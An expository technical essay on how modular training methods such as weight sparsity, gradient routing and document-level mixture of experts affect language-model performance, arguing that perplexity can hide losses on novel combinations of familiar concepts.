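# Testing the Cost of Modular Neural Networks on New Combinations of Known Concepts

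## Modular circuits, performance and new combinations: the question

A neural network is a large collection of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts those weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Ordinary training does not push the network to keep different computations separate, and the same unit usually takes part in many unrelated ones. This makes it hard to work out how a trained language model performs a particular task, and hard to change one behavior without disturbing others. Modular training is any training method or architecture meant to make a network divide its work among separate internal parts.

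Training a network to be modular usually worsens its performance. Researchers tend to report this as a slight drop in its ability to predict text like the text it trained on. That measure doesn't show whether dividing the network into parts also changes how well it handles new combinations of familiar concepts. There are good arguments both that the division should help and that it should hurt.

### Circuits and modules

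A circuit is the subset of a network's units and connections that carries out one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI give an unusually complete example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, then looked for the circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one unit is active on any opening quote, and a second unit is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head (a component that copies information from one position in the text to another) uses the first unit to find the opening quote and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which mark comes next. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

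Gao and colleagues checked circuits like this one using ablation, which means removing or freezing part of a network to see which behaviour suffers. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, but its performance fell badly when they froze only the few nodes inside it.

A module is a part of a network that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the rest. Unlike a circuit, it is defined without reference to behaviour. A circuit can run through several modules, and circuits can overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Even in the tidy quotation-mark circuit, the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

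### Wiring, division of labour and reuse

People use the word "modular" for several properties that can come apart. Structural modularity is about wiring: many connections inside each part and few between parts. The usual score for it is Q, which compares the share of connections that fall inside parts with the share one would expect if the same connections ran at random. For two equally large modules with full wiring inside each, and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, derive

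Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every unit connects to every other, and ½ when no connection crosses the boundary.

Functional modularity means that each part does a distinct job. Béna and Goodman found that modular wiring does not reliably produce it, even on a task that should make it easy. Each of two modules, with 25 units apiece, receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The digit the network should report depends on whether the two are both odd or both even, so each module could in principle recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit. Specialisation, the degree to which one module handles one piece of the task, was weak even in networks with Q above 0.4, which by the formula have fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections. It rose sharply only when Q came close to its maximum. The networks were tiny and the task artificial, but it favoured specialisation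 about as much as a task can.

Conversely, a network can divide labour with no visible boundary in its wiring. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such a division using double dissociation, a test from neuroscience. Damage to one part must impair the first function and spare the second, and damage to another part must do the opposite. They trained networks on 11 small cognitive tasks and picked two that have no computation in common. In one type of network, sorting individual neurons by task and ablating each group gave a dissociation score of 0.00, because the collateral damage swamped any selective effect. When they instead searched for patterns of activity spread across many neurons and ablated those, the score rose to 0.47, so a researcher who had inspected only single neurons would have called this network non-modular.

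Reuse, where one part serves many different inputs, is distinct from specialisation. A network might contain one detector for the colour of cars and another for the colour of flowers, both highly specialised but neither used for anything else. In the survey *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) include reuse in their definition of modularity, which requires that each module has a unique purpose and that the system uses it consistently for that purpose. Trained networks often do not meet this definition. Béna and Goodman note that even networks with functionally specialised parts do not always combine them to solve larger problems.

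An experiment by Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, helps to distinguish specialisation from reuse. They trained a small network on five arithmetic rules, with a penalty that favours few connections, and extracted the weights that mattered most for each rule. They could then rebuild a composite calculation by joining the extracted parts along new pathways, without retraining. The parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers did the rewiring, and a network given an unfamiliar input has no such help.

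### What modular circuits are for, and what they cost

The first attraction of modular circuits is that they are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues traced another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text grows, so they predicted that a long enough nested list would make the model choose the wrong ending, and it did. Without knowing the mechanism, a tester could have found this fault only by chance. The same kind of list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

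Second, modularity can make a network easier to edit. If a part does one job and little else depends on it, a developer can update, replace or remove it without affecting the network's other abilities. Modularity can also supply an ability that can't be taught directly for lack of training data. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of parsing the grammar of Guaraní, a South American language. Nobody has enough annotated text to train a system for this task, but a developer can train one module for Guaraní and another for parsing, then run them together.

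However, the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues need 100 to 1000 times more computation, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable ability, and the researchers call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". That is an extreme case, but smaller drawbacks also put developers off. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, describe what held back an earlier design, the neural module network, which assembles a new network from ready-made parts for each question. Choosing the parts and how to connect them took a lot of expert knowledge, and generic models often performed just as well without it.

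A developer considering a modular method therefore wants to know its modularity cost, which is how much worse a modular network performs on a stated measure than a matched ordinary network, meaning one trained without any pressure towards modularity. The choice of measure matters because a modular network can do worse on one measure and better on another.

The usual measure of a language model's performance is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Lower perplexity is better, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Researchers normally compute perplexity on in-distribution text, which comes from the same source as the training data. For a model trained on a collection of Python programs, that means other programs from the same collection.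 Out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs in a stated way, for example programs with more deeply nested lists than any in the training set.

New combinations are one such stated difference. A primitive is a basic concept, word or function that makes up part of a larger input. A novel combination is a test input whose primitives all occurred in training, but never together in this way. In an example from Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" will probably understand "brown cat" too. Compositional generalisation means correct behaviour on novel combinations.

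### The red ball

Suppose a network must name the colour and shape of an object in a picture. In training it sees red cubes and blue balls. After training, it sees a red ball for the first time.

The test would be unfair with only those two kinds of training picture. The red objects would be exactly the cubes, so "red" could equally be the name of the shape. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) raises this problem for a real benchmark, noting that training doesn't reward a model that never sees a red cube for learning that "red" refers to colour. Adding a third colour and a third shape removes the ambiguity.

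| | cube | ball | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | held out | seen |
| **blue** | held out | seen | seen |
| **green** | seen | seen | held out |

A modular network might have one part for colour and one for shape. Suppose the colour part has learned "red" from cubes and cones, and the shape part has learned "ball" from blue and green examples. A red ball then requires each part to do something it has already done many times, so the network should succeed.

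There is a neat piece of algebra behind this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, consider networks that represent an object internally as a sum, one vector for its colour plus one for its shape. In such a network

red ball = red cube − green cube + green ball,

because the "cube" and "green" terms cancel. All three objects on the right were in the training set, so the network's existing representations already fix the one for the red ball. Uselis and colleagues proved that with sums of this kind, two observed combinations per colour and per shape are enough for perfect generalisation to all the rest. The grid above has exactly two in each row and column.

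A second network is just as modular but is divided differently. It has separate parts for cubes, balls and cones, and each part identifies the colours of its own objects. This network has to learn "red" twice, once in the cube part and once in the cone part, and neither helps the ball part, which has been trained only on blue and green balls. The network may well label a red ball "green". It may also answer correctly if the early layers pass a common colour signal to every part. Such sharing is plausible because Shi and colleagues found that the early layers of their networks continued to serve several rules at once while the deeper layers specialised.

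Both networks can score perfectly on the six familiar combinations, and their wiring can have the same Q. They differ in their generalisation gap, which is accuracy on familiar combinations minus accuracy on novel ones. The gap should be near zero for the first network but could be very large for the second, because each of the second network's parts lacks the colour it will be tested on.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, distinguish a network that solves sub-problems separately and combines the results from one that stores a template for the whole conjunction, such as "blue circle". An ordinary network could fall anywhere between the two, and some lean towards templates. In a test from *CLEVR* (2016), cubes and cylinders swapped colour palettes after training, and one model's accuracy on questions about their colours dropped from 85% to 51%. Modular training therefore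 has room to improve accuracy on new combinations.

### Two opposed predictions

The hopeful prediction is that modular training narrows the generalisation gap, because it pushes the network towards parts that work independently of each other. Jarvis and colleagues worked out how far this could reduce the number of training examples needed in a simplified setting. Their setting has eight objects, each described by three two-valued features (size, shape, colour) and a label of its own. A network that learns the whole mapping in one piece must see all eight objects, but a part that handles only the three features needs just three suitably different ones, which a random pick of four objects will contain 91% of the time. In their mathematical model, non-modular networks never learned the solution that needs fewer examples, although they could represent it.

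But the modular networks in the same analysis generalised fully only when the boundary between modules exactly separated the features from the private labels. The gloomy prediction also rests on this condition. If the boundary is in the wrong place, modular training cuts the connections that might have let the ball part reuse what the cube part had learned about "red", and the gap widens. The connections between modules matter too. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the same modules and changed only how they were connected, and the hardest version of their test needed a layout that matched the structure of the question.

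Good boundaries are not quite sufficient either, because the network still has to combine the outputs of the colour part and the shape part. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that a novel input can connect familiar modules through an interface that was never used in training. Lepori and colleagues describe a system that represents colour and shape quite separately but still labels a blue circle red, because it has learned to assign blue a low probability. A wrong answer about the red ball is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a part for "red".

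Modular training can't be relied on to find the right boundary, because a general penalty on connections contains no information about where that boundary is. Much probably depends on the training data. When Béna and Goodman made their two digits more likely to match, specialisation disappeared, since knowing one digit made the other easier to predict. Uselis and colleagues found that ordinary vision networks arrived at the additive colour-plus-shape form only after training on a wide variety of combinations, and that more pictures of the same combinations did not help. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for image generators, with the number of distinct combinations mattering more than the size of the dataset. If nearly everything red in the training data is a cube, a network that divides its work by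 shape loses almost nothing on familiar examples, and a penalty on connections gives it little reason to divide the work any other way.

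## How networks are made modular, and the costs their authors report

Methods of modular training differ most in how they set the boundaries between modules. A researcher can draw the boundaries in advance, sort the training data so that each kind trains its own module, or let the boundaries follow some grouping that already exists in the data. A researcher can also draw no boundaries, limit the number of connections, and see what structure training produces. Developers disagree about what counts as a cost, so their figures are hard to compare.

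### Removing most of the connections

Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse models without setting boundaries between modules. The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, and most have eight layers. At the start of training, every weight can take any value. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The procedure still computes updates for weights at zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

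The reasoning is that a unit with few connections can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept over many units takes many connections, so the network does better when each concept has a few units of its own.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must follow a variable's name with either `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the program earlier defined the variable as a set or as a string. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while holding the loss at 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86%, and then counted the remaining connections. They ran the same procedure on an ordinary network with the same pretraining loss (the average loss per token on text like the training text) and found that the ordinary network's circuits were about 16 times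 larger.

An ordinary network reaches any given loss with far less compute, and comparing the two networks at equal loss hides this difference. Gao and colleagues plot each model's pretraining loss against the size of its circuits, and the best available trade-offs between the two form a frontier. Allowing fewer nonzero weights moves a model along the frontier, towards smaller circuits and higher loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shifts the frontier itself, improving both loss and circuit size, because the same number of connections can be placed in more positions and each unit has fewer of them.

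Widening the network also adds computation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion on everything else. It can't make good use of the faster rate when a matrix's nonzero entries are scattered, which is one reason these models need so much more computation than ordinary ones. The method also seems to get harder to use with scale. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

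Gao and colleagues measure "capability" on this frontier only by pretraining loss. The text is Python code generated by OpenAI's own models, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off as sparsity degrading "task performance". That may well be true, but Gao and colleagues did not plot task performance, and a reader of the survey could easily think the frontier covers more than it does.

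Even as a measure of prediction, the loss reflects more than the sparse circuits. Gao and colleagues added one dense component, a table of about 4.2 million entries, one for every pair of the model's 2,048 tokens, which adjusts each prediction according to the token just before it. They included it so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store which token usually follows which, and it improves the loss. The design is sensible because such a table is easy to understand, but it means that part of the model's success on familiar text comes from a lookup table, which can't help combine concepts.

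The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are mostly the same ones that ordinary models predict poorly, and the correlation is about as strong as between two ordinary models that started from different random weights. So on familiar text, the harm from sparsity does not seem to be concentrated on particular tokens. However, novel combinations will be rare or absent in such text, so the comparison provides little evidence about them. Gao and colleagues report no test of them.

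### What the surviving weights do

Small circuits are useful only if a person can tell what their pieces do. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, from July 2026, tests this one weight at a time. The researchers set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text corpus where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those places to a language model. It then wrote short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters, for example where the current token is `import` or `from`.

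A function passed only if restoring the weight at the positions it picked out undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The researchers also rejected any function that picked out more than half of all positions, because a function that is always true would meet both conditions without showing where the weight matters. They then scored the best function for each weight again on ten new samples of text.

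About 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed this strict version of the test. In a second sparse model, trained on simple children's stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design and training text. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model trained on general text, 0.4% passed. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which the strict results only partly support. The ordering was the same with each of four language models writing the functions, though the percentages moved by up to about 30 points on the looser version of the test.

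The functions that passed are very local. Most look up a single token, and they rarely use more than two or three neighbouring ones. One unit in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights specialise by length, with separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Parts this narrow could be good building blocks for new combinations or fragments of memorised patterns. Which they are depends on how freely later layers can combine them, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't show that.

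The same work contains one of the few measurements of a weight-sparse model outside its training distribution. The researchers measured the code model's loss on several sources to confirm that they had chosen suitable text. The loss was 2.34 on Python code, 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, which correspond to perplexities of about 10, 40 and 90. Such a rise is expected in a model trained on code. It would be more informative to repeat the measurement on an ordinary network with a loss of 2.34 on Python. A smaller rise there would mean that sparsity hurts performance outside the training distribution, which the frontier does not measure. There is no such comparison, and these texts are different material rather than new combinations of familiar material.

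### Penalising connections that cross a boundary

Weight sparsity treats all connections alike. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, instead divide each layer into modules before training and penalise only the connections that run between them. Their measure, clusterability, is the share of a layer's total squared weight that lies inside modules:

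C = (sum of *w*² over connections within a module) / (sum of *w*² over all connections).

C is 1 when no connection crosses a boundary. With *k* equal modules and random weights it is about 1/*k*. Because the weights are squared, one crossing connection of strength 0.4 counts as much as sixteen of strength 0.1, so the penalty falls mainly on strong links between modules. Training then minimises

L = (ordinary loss) − λC,

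where λ sets how much modularity matters relative to performance. Golechha and colleagues mostly used four modules and λ = 40.

Ordinary networks score poorly on this measure. Golechha and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to look for the best way to split a layer in two in a network trained to classify small photographs. Their split scored C = 0.6, while a random split would score 0.5. The algorithm found no boundary in the wiring that matched whatever structure the network had.

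For the modular networks, Golechha and colleagues assigned neighbouring units to the same module, because starting from clusters found by the algorithm gave only a slight early advantage that disappeared during training. Arbitrary boundaries are harmless in a new network, whose units are interchangeable before training, but less clearly harmless in an already trained one, where they can split a working circuit and training has to rebuild what the penalty cuts. Golechha and colleagues worked with both kinds of network. They applied the penalty to image classifiers and a small transformer that learned arithmetic, and also fine-tuned (trained further) three existing language models: GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Gemma on chemistry questions.

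The penalty made circuits smaller. In the photograph classifier, the circuits for each label had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleted connections do not fully account for the difference.

It did not make the modules more specialised. In the photograph classifier, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of units in the ordinary network also specialised in particular labels. In Gemma, neither the modules nor comparable groups of units in the ordinary model specialised in any category of chemistry question. Like Béna and Goodman's digit networks, these networks had clear boundaries in their wiring without a matching division of function.

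Golechha and colleagues describe the effect on performance mostly in words. They conclude that circuits shrank "without a decrease in overall performance" on the models and tasks they studied, yet they also report that the modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one. For GPT-2, they instead asked how high clusterability could go in each layer before performance began to drop. The result is useful, but the method fixes the performance loss at zero by design and measures it only on the fine-tuning task.

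Their theory suggests why modularity might hurt some networks and not others. A layer of *n* units can represent far more than *n* features if each feature is a direction in the space of activity and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially, roughly as *e*^(*cn*), where *c* depends on how much overlap between features the network can tolerate. If each feature has to fit inside one of four equal modules, the number falls to about 4*e*^(*cn*/4). A small image classifier may never come near either limit. A language model needs many more features, so the reduction could plausibly hurt it, though nobody has shown that this happened to Gemma.

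The arithmetic task deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. It is trained on some of the possible pairs and tested on others, so each test pair is a new combination of familiar numbers. The network solved the task completely with every component fully clusterable, so strict separation between modules does not rule out generalising to new pairs. The evidence is thin, though, because ordinary networks also solve this task, and Golechha and colleagues enlarged the training set to speed up generalisation.

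### Choosing which data trains which part

A researcher who knows what each module should do can say so during training. Networks learn by passing an error signal backwards from the output, and each weight changes according to the signal that reaches it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control where the signal goes. For each piece of training data the researcher supplies a mask, a set of numbers that determine how much of the signal passes each point in the network. If *a* is the activity of a layer and *m* its mask, the layer passes on

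*m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·stop(*a*),

where stop(*a*) has the same value as *a* but blocks the error signal. The two terms always add up to *a*, so the network's prediction is the same whatever the mask. Only the learning changes. With *m* = 0, the example teaches nothing to the weights behind that point, and with *m* = 1 it teaches them as usual.

In a simple demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the picture. They sent the training signal from the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and the signal from 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that favours small values. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from only the half assigned to 5 to 9. It reproduced 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time.

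When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary network on only five of the digits, its compressed code also worked well for the five it had never seen, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing removed much of this sharing of features between digits. That is the purpose of the method when the goal is to delete an ability, but it is a reason for concern if modules are meant to help with unfamiliar inputs, because a boundary between two sets of digits also separates strokes that both sets could have used.

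In language models the separation was less strict, which may be an advantage because units that stay available to every input can be reused in ways that sealed-off units can't. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and sent the learning signal for the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal activity. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed anywhere, an effect they call absorption. They attribute it to the whole network staying active when it makes predictions. By their account, a unit that learned from "California" can also help with related words, which puts the rest of the network under less pressure to learn the same thing. They did not see absorption in DEMix, an earlier design that switches on only one module per layer at a time.

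Cloud and colleagues mainly use the method to remove dangerous knowledge. In their largest experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "virus" and "DNA", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. The loss on ordinary educational web pages rose from 2.93 to 4.86 (perplexity from about 19 to about 130). Briefly retraining the model on similar web pages undid nearly all of this increase. They also tried to bring the virology back by retraining on two relevant texts. After both steps, the loss on web pages was only 0.032 above its starting point, while the loss on texts about hazardous biology was still 0.182 above its own.

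The figure of 0.032 is the difference between the routed model before and after the deletion, so it does not measure the cost of modularity. If routing had already made the model worse than an ordinary one, that damage would be present in both measurements and would cancel out. Measuring the cost of modularity requires a second model trained on the same text without masks.

In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and used routing to remove the topic of forests and trees, which a fifth of the stories mentioned. They compared the model's loss on the remaining stories with that of models treated in other ways, including one trained only on those stories. Routing increased this loss, and the increase grew with the amount of data they routed. But when only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed the topic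 more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. Both results concern familiar kinds of stories, and Cloud and colleagues report no test in which the model had to combine retained concepts in a new way.

### Letting documents group the experts

Labelling data takes work, and the labels may divide the data in the wrong places. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead groups text by document, a division that almost any collection of text already has.

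EMO is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a standard mixture of experts, the experts do not form useful groups, because the router selects them separately for each token and they tend to specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation. A mathematics text therefore uses most of the experts at some point, and removing any large share of them seriously harms performance.

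Wang and colleagues make every token in a document choose from the same pool. The router first gives each token a probability for every expert. The training procedure averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages:

D = the top *d* experts by (1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the document and *p*ₜ the router's probabilities for token *t*. Experts outside D get a probability of zero, the rest scale up to fill the gap, and each token then picks its own experts from D in the usual way. If *d* equals the number of experts a token uses, all tokens in the document share exactly the same ones. If *d* equals the number of experts available to the router, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts.

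Mixtures of experts usually also have a penalty that spreads the work evenly, so that a few experts don't do everything. This penalty is commonly computed over a handful of documents at a time. It then pushes the tokens of one document towards different experts, while the shared pool restricts them to the same small set, and this conflict made training unstable. Wang and colleagues fixed this by balancing the work over many more documents. They also drew the pool size *d* at random for each document, from 8 to 127, because a model trained with one pool size worked badly with any other. The pool therefore held about half of the 127 experts on average, and for many documents the constraint was slight.

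The resulting model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. The two models differ only in their training objective, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. They repeated the comparison with 130 billion tokens.

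| Accuracy, % | Standard, 1 trillion | EMO, 1 trillion | Standard, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five generative tasks | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

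Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the standard model. Their table has no error bars, so judging this claim takes some arithmetic.

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the 1.9-point gap at 1 trillion tokens is about 25 problems. If the two models' results were independent, chance alone would produce differences of around 1.3 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. The lead on MMLU is only 0.4 points on a test with thousands of questions, and there is no good reason to think it reflects a real advantage.

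The pattern across rows is harder to dismiss, because EMO is behind on the same four measures at both training budgets and ahead on the same one. If the differences were noise, the chance of all five signs matching across the two budgets would be about 1 in 32, or somewhat higher because the tests overlap in what they measure. On the generative tasks, where the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one, EMO is behind by 1.8 points at both budgets. That figure is an average over five tests, so it is steadier than a single score.

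The standard model's score on the generative tasks rose by 8.7 points as its training went from 130 billion to 1 trillion tokens. That is almost three doublings, so it gained about 3 points per doubling. A deficit of 1.8 points is therefore worth roughly 0.6 of a doubling, which is what the standard model would lose by training on about a third less text. The same calculation gives almost the same answer for the multiple-choice tests, for MMLU-Pro and for GSM8K. The estimate is crude because it draws a straight line through two points, but the similar results fit a small, general loss of ability better than random errors. The main doubt is how much two runs of the same recipe would differ, which the table doesn't show. The deficit is probably real, and "match" is a little generous.

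In return, EMO works with most of its experts removed, which is valuable to anyone who needs to run a model in limited memory. It loses about 1 percentage point when only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject are kept, and about 3 when only an eighth are kept. The standard model loses about 10 and 15 points in the same two cases.

The effect of the new grouping on novel combinations is less clear. EMO's experts specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code, while the standard model's experts specialise in punctuation and parts of speech. An expert on prepositions is useful in any text, but an expert on biology may have learned its own version of skills that other subjects also need, much as the cube part and the cone part each had to learn "red" separately. A question that joins two subjects which rarely share a document would then use experts that were rarely active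 together in training. This may not be a serious problem, because one expert is always active, and for some documents the model could choose freely from nearly all the others. The five groups of tests don't separate familiar pairings of subjects from unfamiliar ones, so they can't show whether the grouping makes unfamiliar pairings harder.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the performance lost to modularity depends on how the modules are divided. They argue that earlier methods, which sorted the training data into fixed subjects and trained an expert on each, were too restrictive and limited the model's overall performance. They also tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, which has the same goal as EMO but a different training objective. Their reproduction did no better than a standard mixture of experts, and it got much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of its experts.

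### The claim that the cost stays small

The most optimistic claim comes from a company, Guide Labs, whose *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* disputes the usual assumption that making a model easier to understand must make it weaker. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and a special layer just before the output that represents the text in terms of concepts. Every prediction is a sum of contributions from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can name, concepts the model discovers for itself, and a remainder term that covers whatever is left. Guide Labs imposed this structure throughout training, and to make that possible it used software to label more than 1 trillion tokens of text with concepts.

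To measure the penalty from the concept layer, Guide Labs trained models of many sizes, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. It did this for two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens. The company reports that the layer adds a "small, fixed" offset to the scaling trend and that the penalty does not grow with model size. It also reports that larger models used the concepts more and separated them more cleanly.

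The company describes the offset as a shift in scaling exponents, the powers in the formulas that relate a model's best size, data or loss to the computation spent on it. The effect of a fixed shift in an exponent changes with the amount of computation, so it is not a fixed penalty. If two quantities follow power laws in computation and their exponents differ by 0.01, the ratio between them changes by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in computation, and it keeps changing after that. The effect on the model depends on which exponents moved and by how much. An exponent that only governs how to divide computation between model size and data could shift without making the model noticeably worse.

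Guide Labs' second piece of evidence is that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times more computation. This is encouraging for the product, but the gap could come from the concept layer, the smaller amount of computation, or other differences in data, design and training. Guide Labs also has an interest in reporting good results for its own model, and other researchers would need to repeat the scaling experiment before it counted as strong evidence.

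Steerling-8B is also only loosely comparable with the other models here. Almost all of its computation happens in an ordinary transformer, and the concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. The layer organises the results of that computation but does not divide the computation into modules, so its cost could be low even if the cost of modular circuits is high. The layer's additive form resembles the colour-plus-shape sums that Uselis and colleagues studied, but Guide Labs' headline results do not measure whether the layer helps with new combinations.

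Gao and colleagues' trade-off does not directly conflict with the company's claim. Sparse wiring constrains every step of the computation and has a large penalty, while a concept layer constrains one step near the end and appears to have a small one. EMO lies between them. The comparisons behind these penalties also differ in kind, and only one includes anything close to a test of new combinations.

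| Method | Cost measure | Comparison | Novel combinations tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sparsity | Pretraining loss on Python code; computation needed | Ordinary networks, some matched on loss | None reported |
| Clusterability loss | Performance on the training task, mostly described in words | The same kind of network without the penalty | Only unseen pairs of numbers in the arithmetic task |
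| Gradient routing | Loss on retained text | The same model before deletion; for the story model, other ways of removing a topic | None reported |
| EMO | Accuracy on five groups of tests | Standard mixture of experts with the same design and data | Not separated from familiar ones |
| Concept layer | Scaling of loss with computation; average benchmark score | The same design without the layer; other developers' models | Not among the headline results |

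## Why perplexity can hide a loss of generalisation

The developers of weight sparsity, gradient routing and the concept layer all measure cost at least partly as loss on text. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale. For a text of *T* tokens *x*₁, …, *x*_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is natural, so the loss on each token is in units called nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of 61% has a loss of 0.5 nats on it, and one that gives it 5% has a loss of 3 nats.

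Perplexity can hide a loss of generalisation in two ways, which need separate fixes. It weights every token equally, so a severe failure on a few tokens may barely change the average. It also covers only the tokens in the test text, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles inputs that never appear there.

### A rare failure in a large average

Suppose an ordinary network has an average loss of 2.5 nats, which is a perplexity of 12.18. One token in every 1,000 depends on a novel combination, such as the word "red" in a caption for a red ball. The ordinary network has a loss of 0.5 on these tokens. A modular network has a loss of 3.0 on them and is otherwise identical. Its average loss is higher by

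0.001 × (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.0025,

and its perplexity is 12.21. The modular network has almost stopped producing the right word for new combinations, and its perplexity is about a quarter of one per cent higher.

More generally, if the loss on a fraction *f* of tokens rises by Δ nats, perplexity is multiplied by *e*^(*f*Δ). If *f* is 0.001 and Δ is about 10 nats, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 20,000 in those cases, but perplexity rises by only 1%, which few people would worry about.

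Small improvements on other tokens can also hide the loss. If the modular network's loss were 0.003 nats lower on the other 99.9% of tokens, its perplexity would be lower than the ordinary network's. Perplexity can hide a gain in the same way. A modular network that handled new combinations far better than an ordinary one would have barely lower perplexity as a result, and a slight loss of fluency would outweigh that gain.

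A larger test text makes the average more precise but doesn't show whether a difference of 0.0025 nats comes from much worse predictions on a few tokens or slightly worse predictions on all of them. Averaging the important tokens separately solves this, but they are hard to identify in ordinary text because nobody has labelled which phrases combine familiar concepts in a new way. The 0.1% in the example is only an illustration, and the real share will depend on the text and on what counts as a combination.

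### Equal loss, different functions

Separate averages are no use if the test text contains no novel combinations at all. If the training source never mentions red balls, in-distribution test text won't either. The average loss over a distribution *P* is

L = Σ *P*(*x*) ℓ(*x*),

where ℓ(*x*) is the loss on input *x*. Any input with *P*(*x*) = 0 drops out of the sum, and the network can do anything on it without affecting L. This is how the two modular networks in the red-ball example can match on the familiar pictures and differ on the new ones.

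*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) describes a network that learned to draw images of two sprites (small figures) from a description of each. It reproduced images from the training distribution almost perfectly but failed when the test covered every possible combination of sprites. The network was given the true description of each sprite, so the failure came from how it had learned to draw them, not from any difficulty in recognising them.

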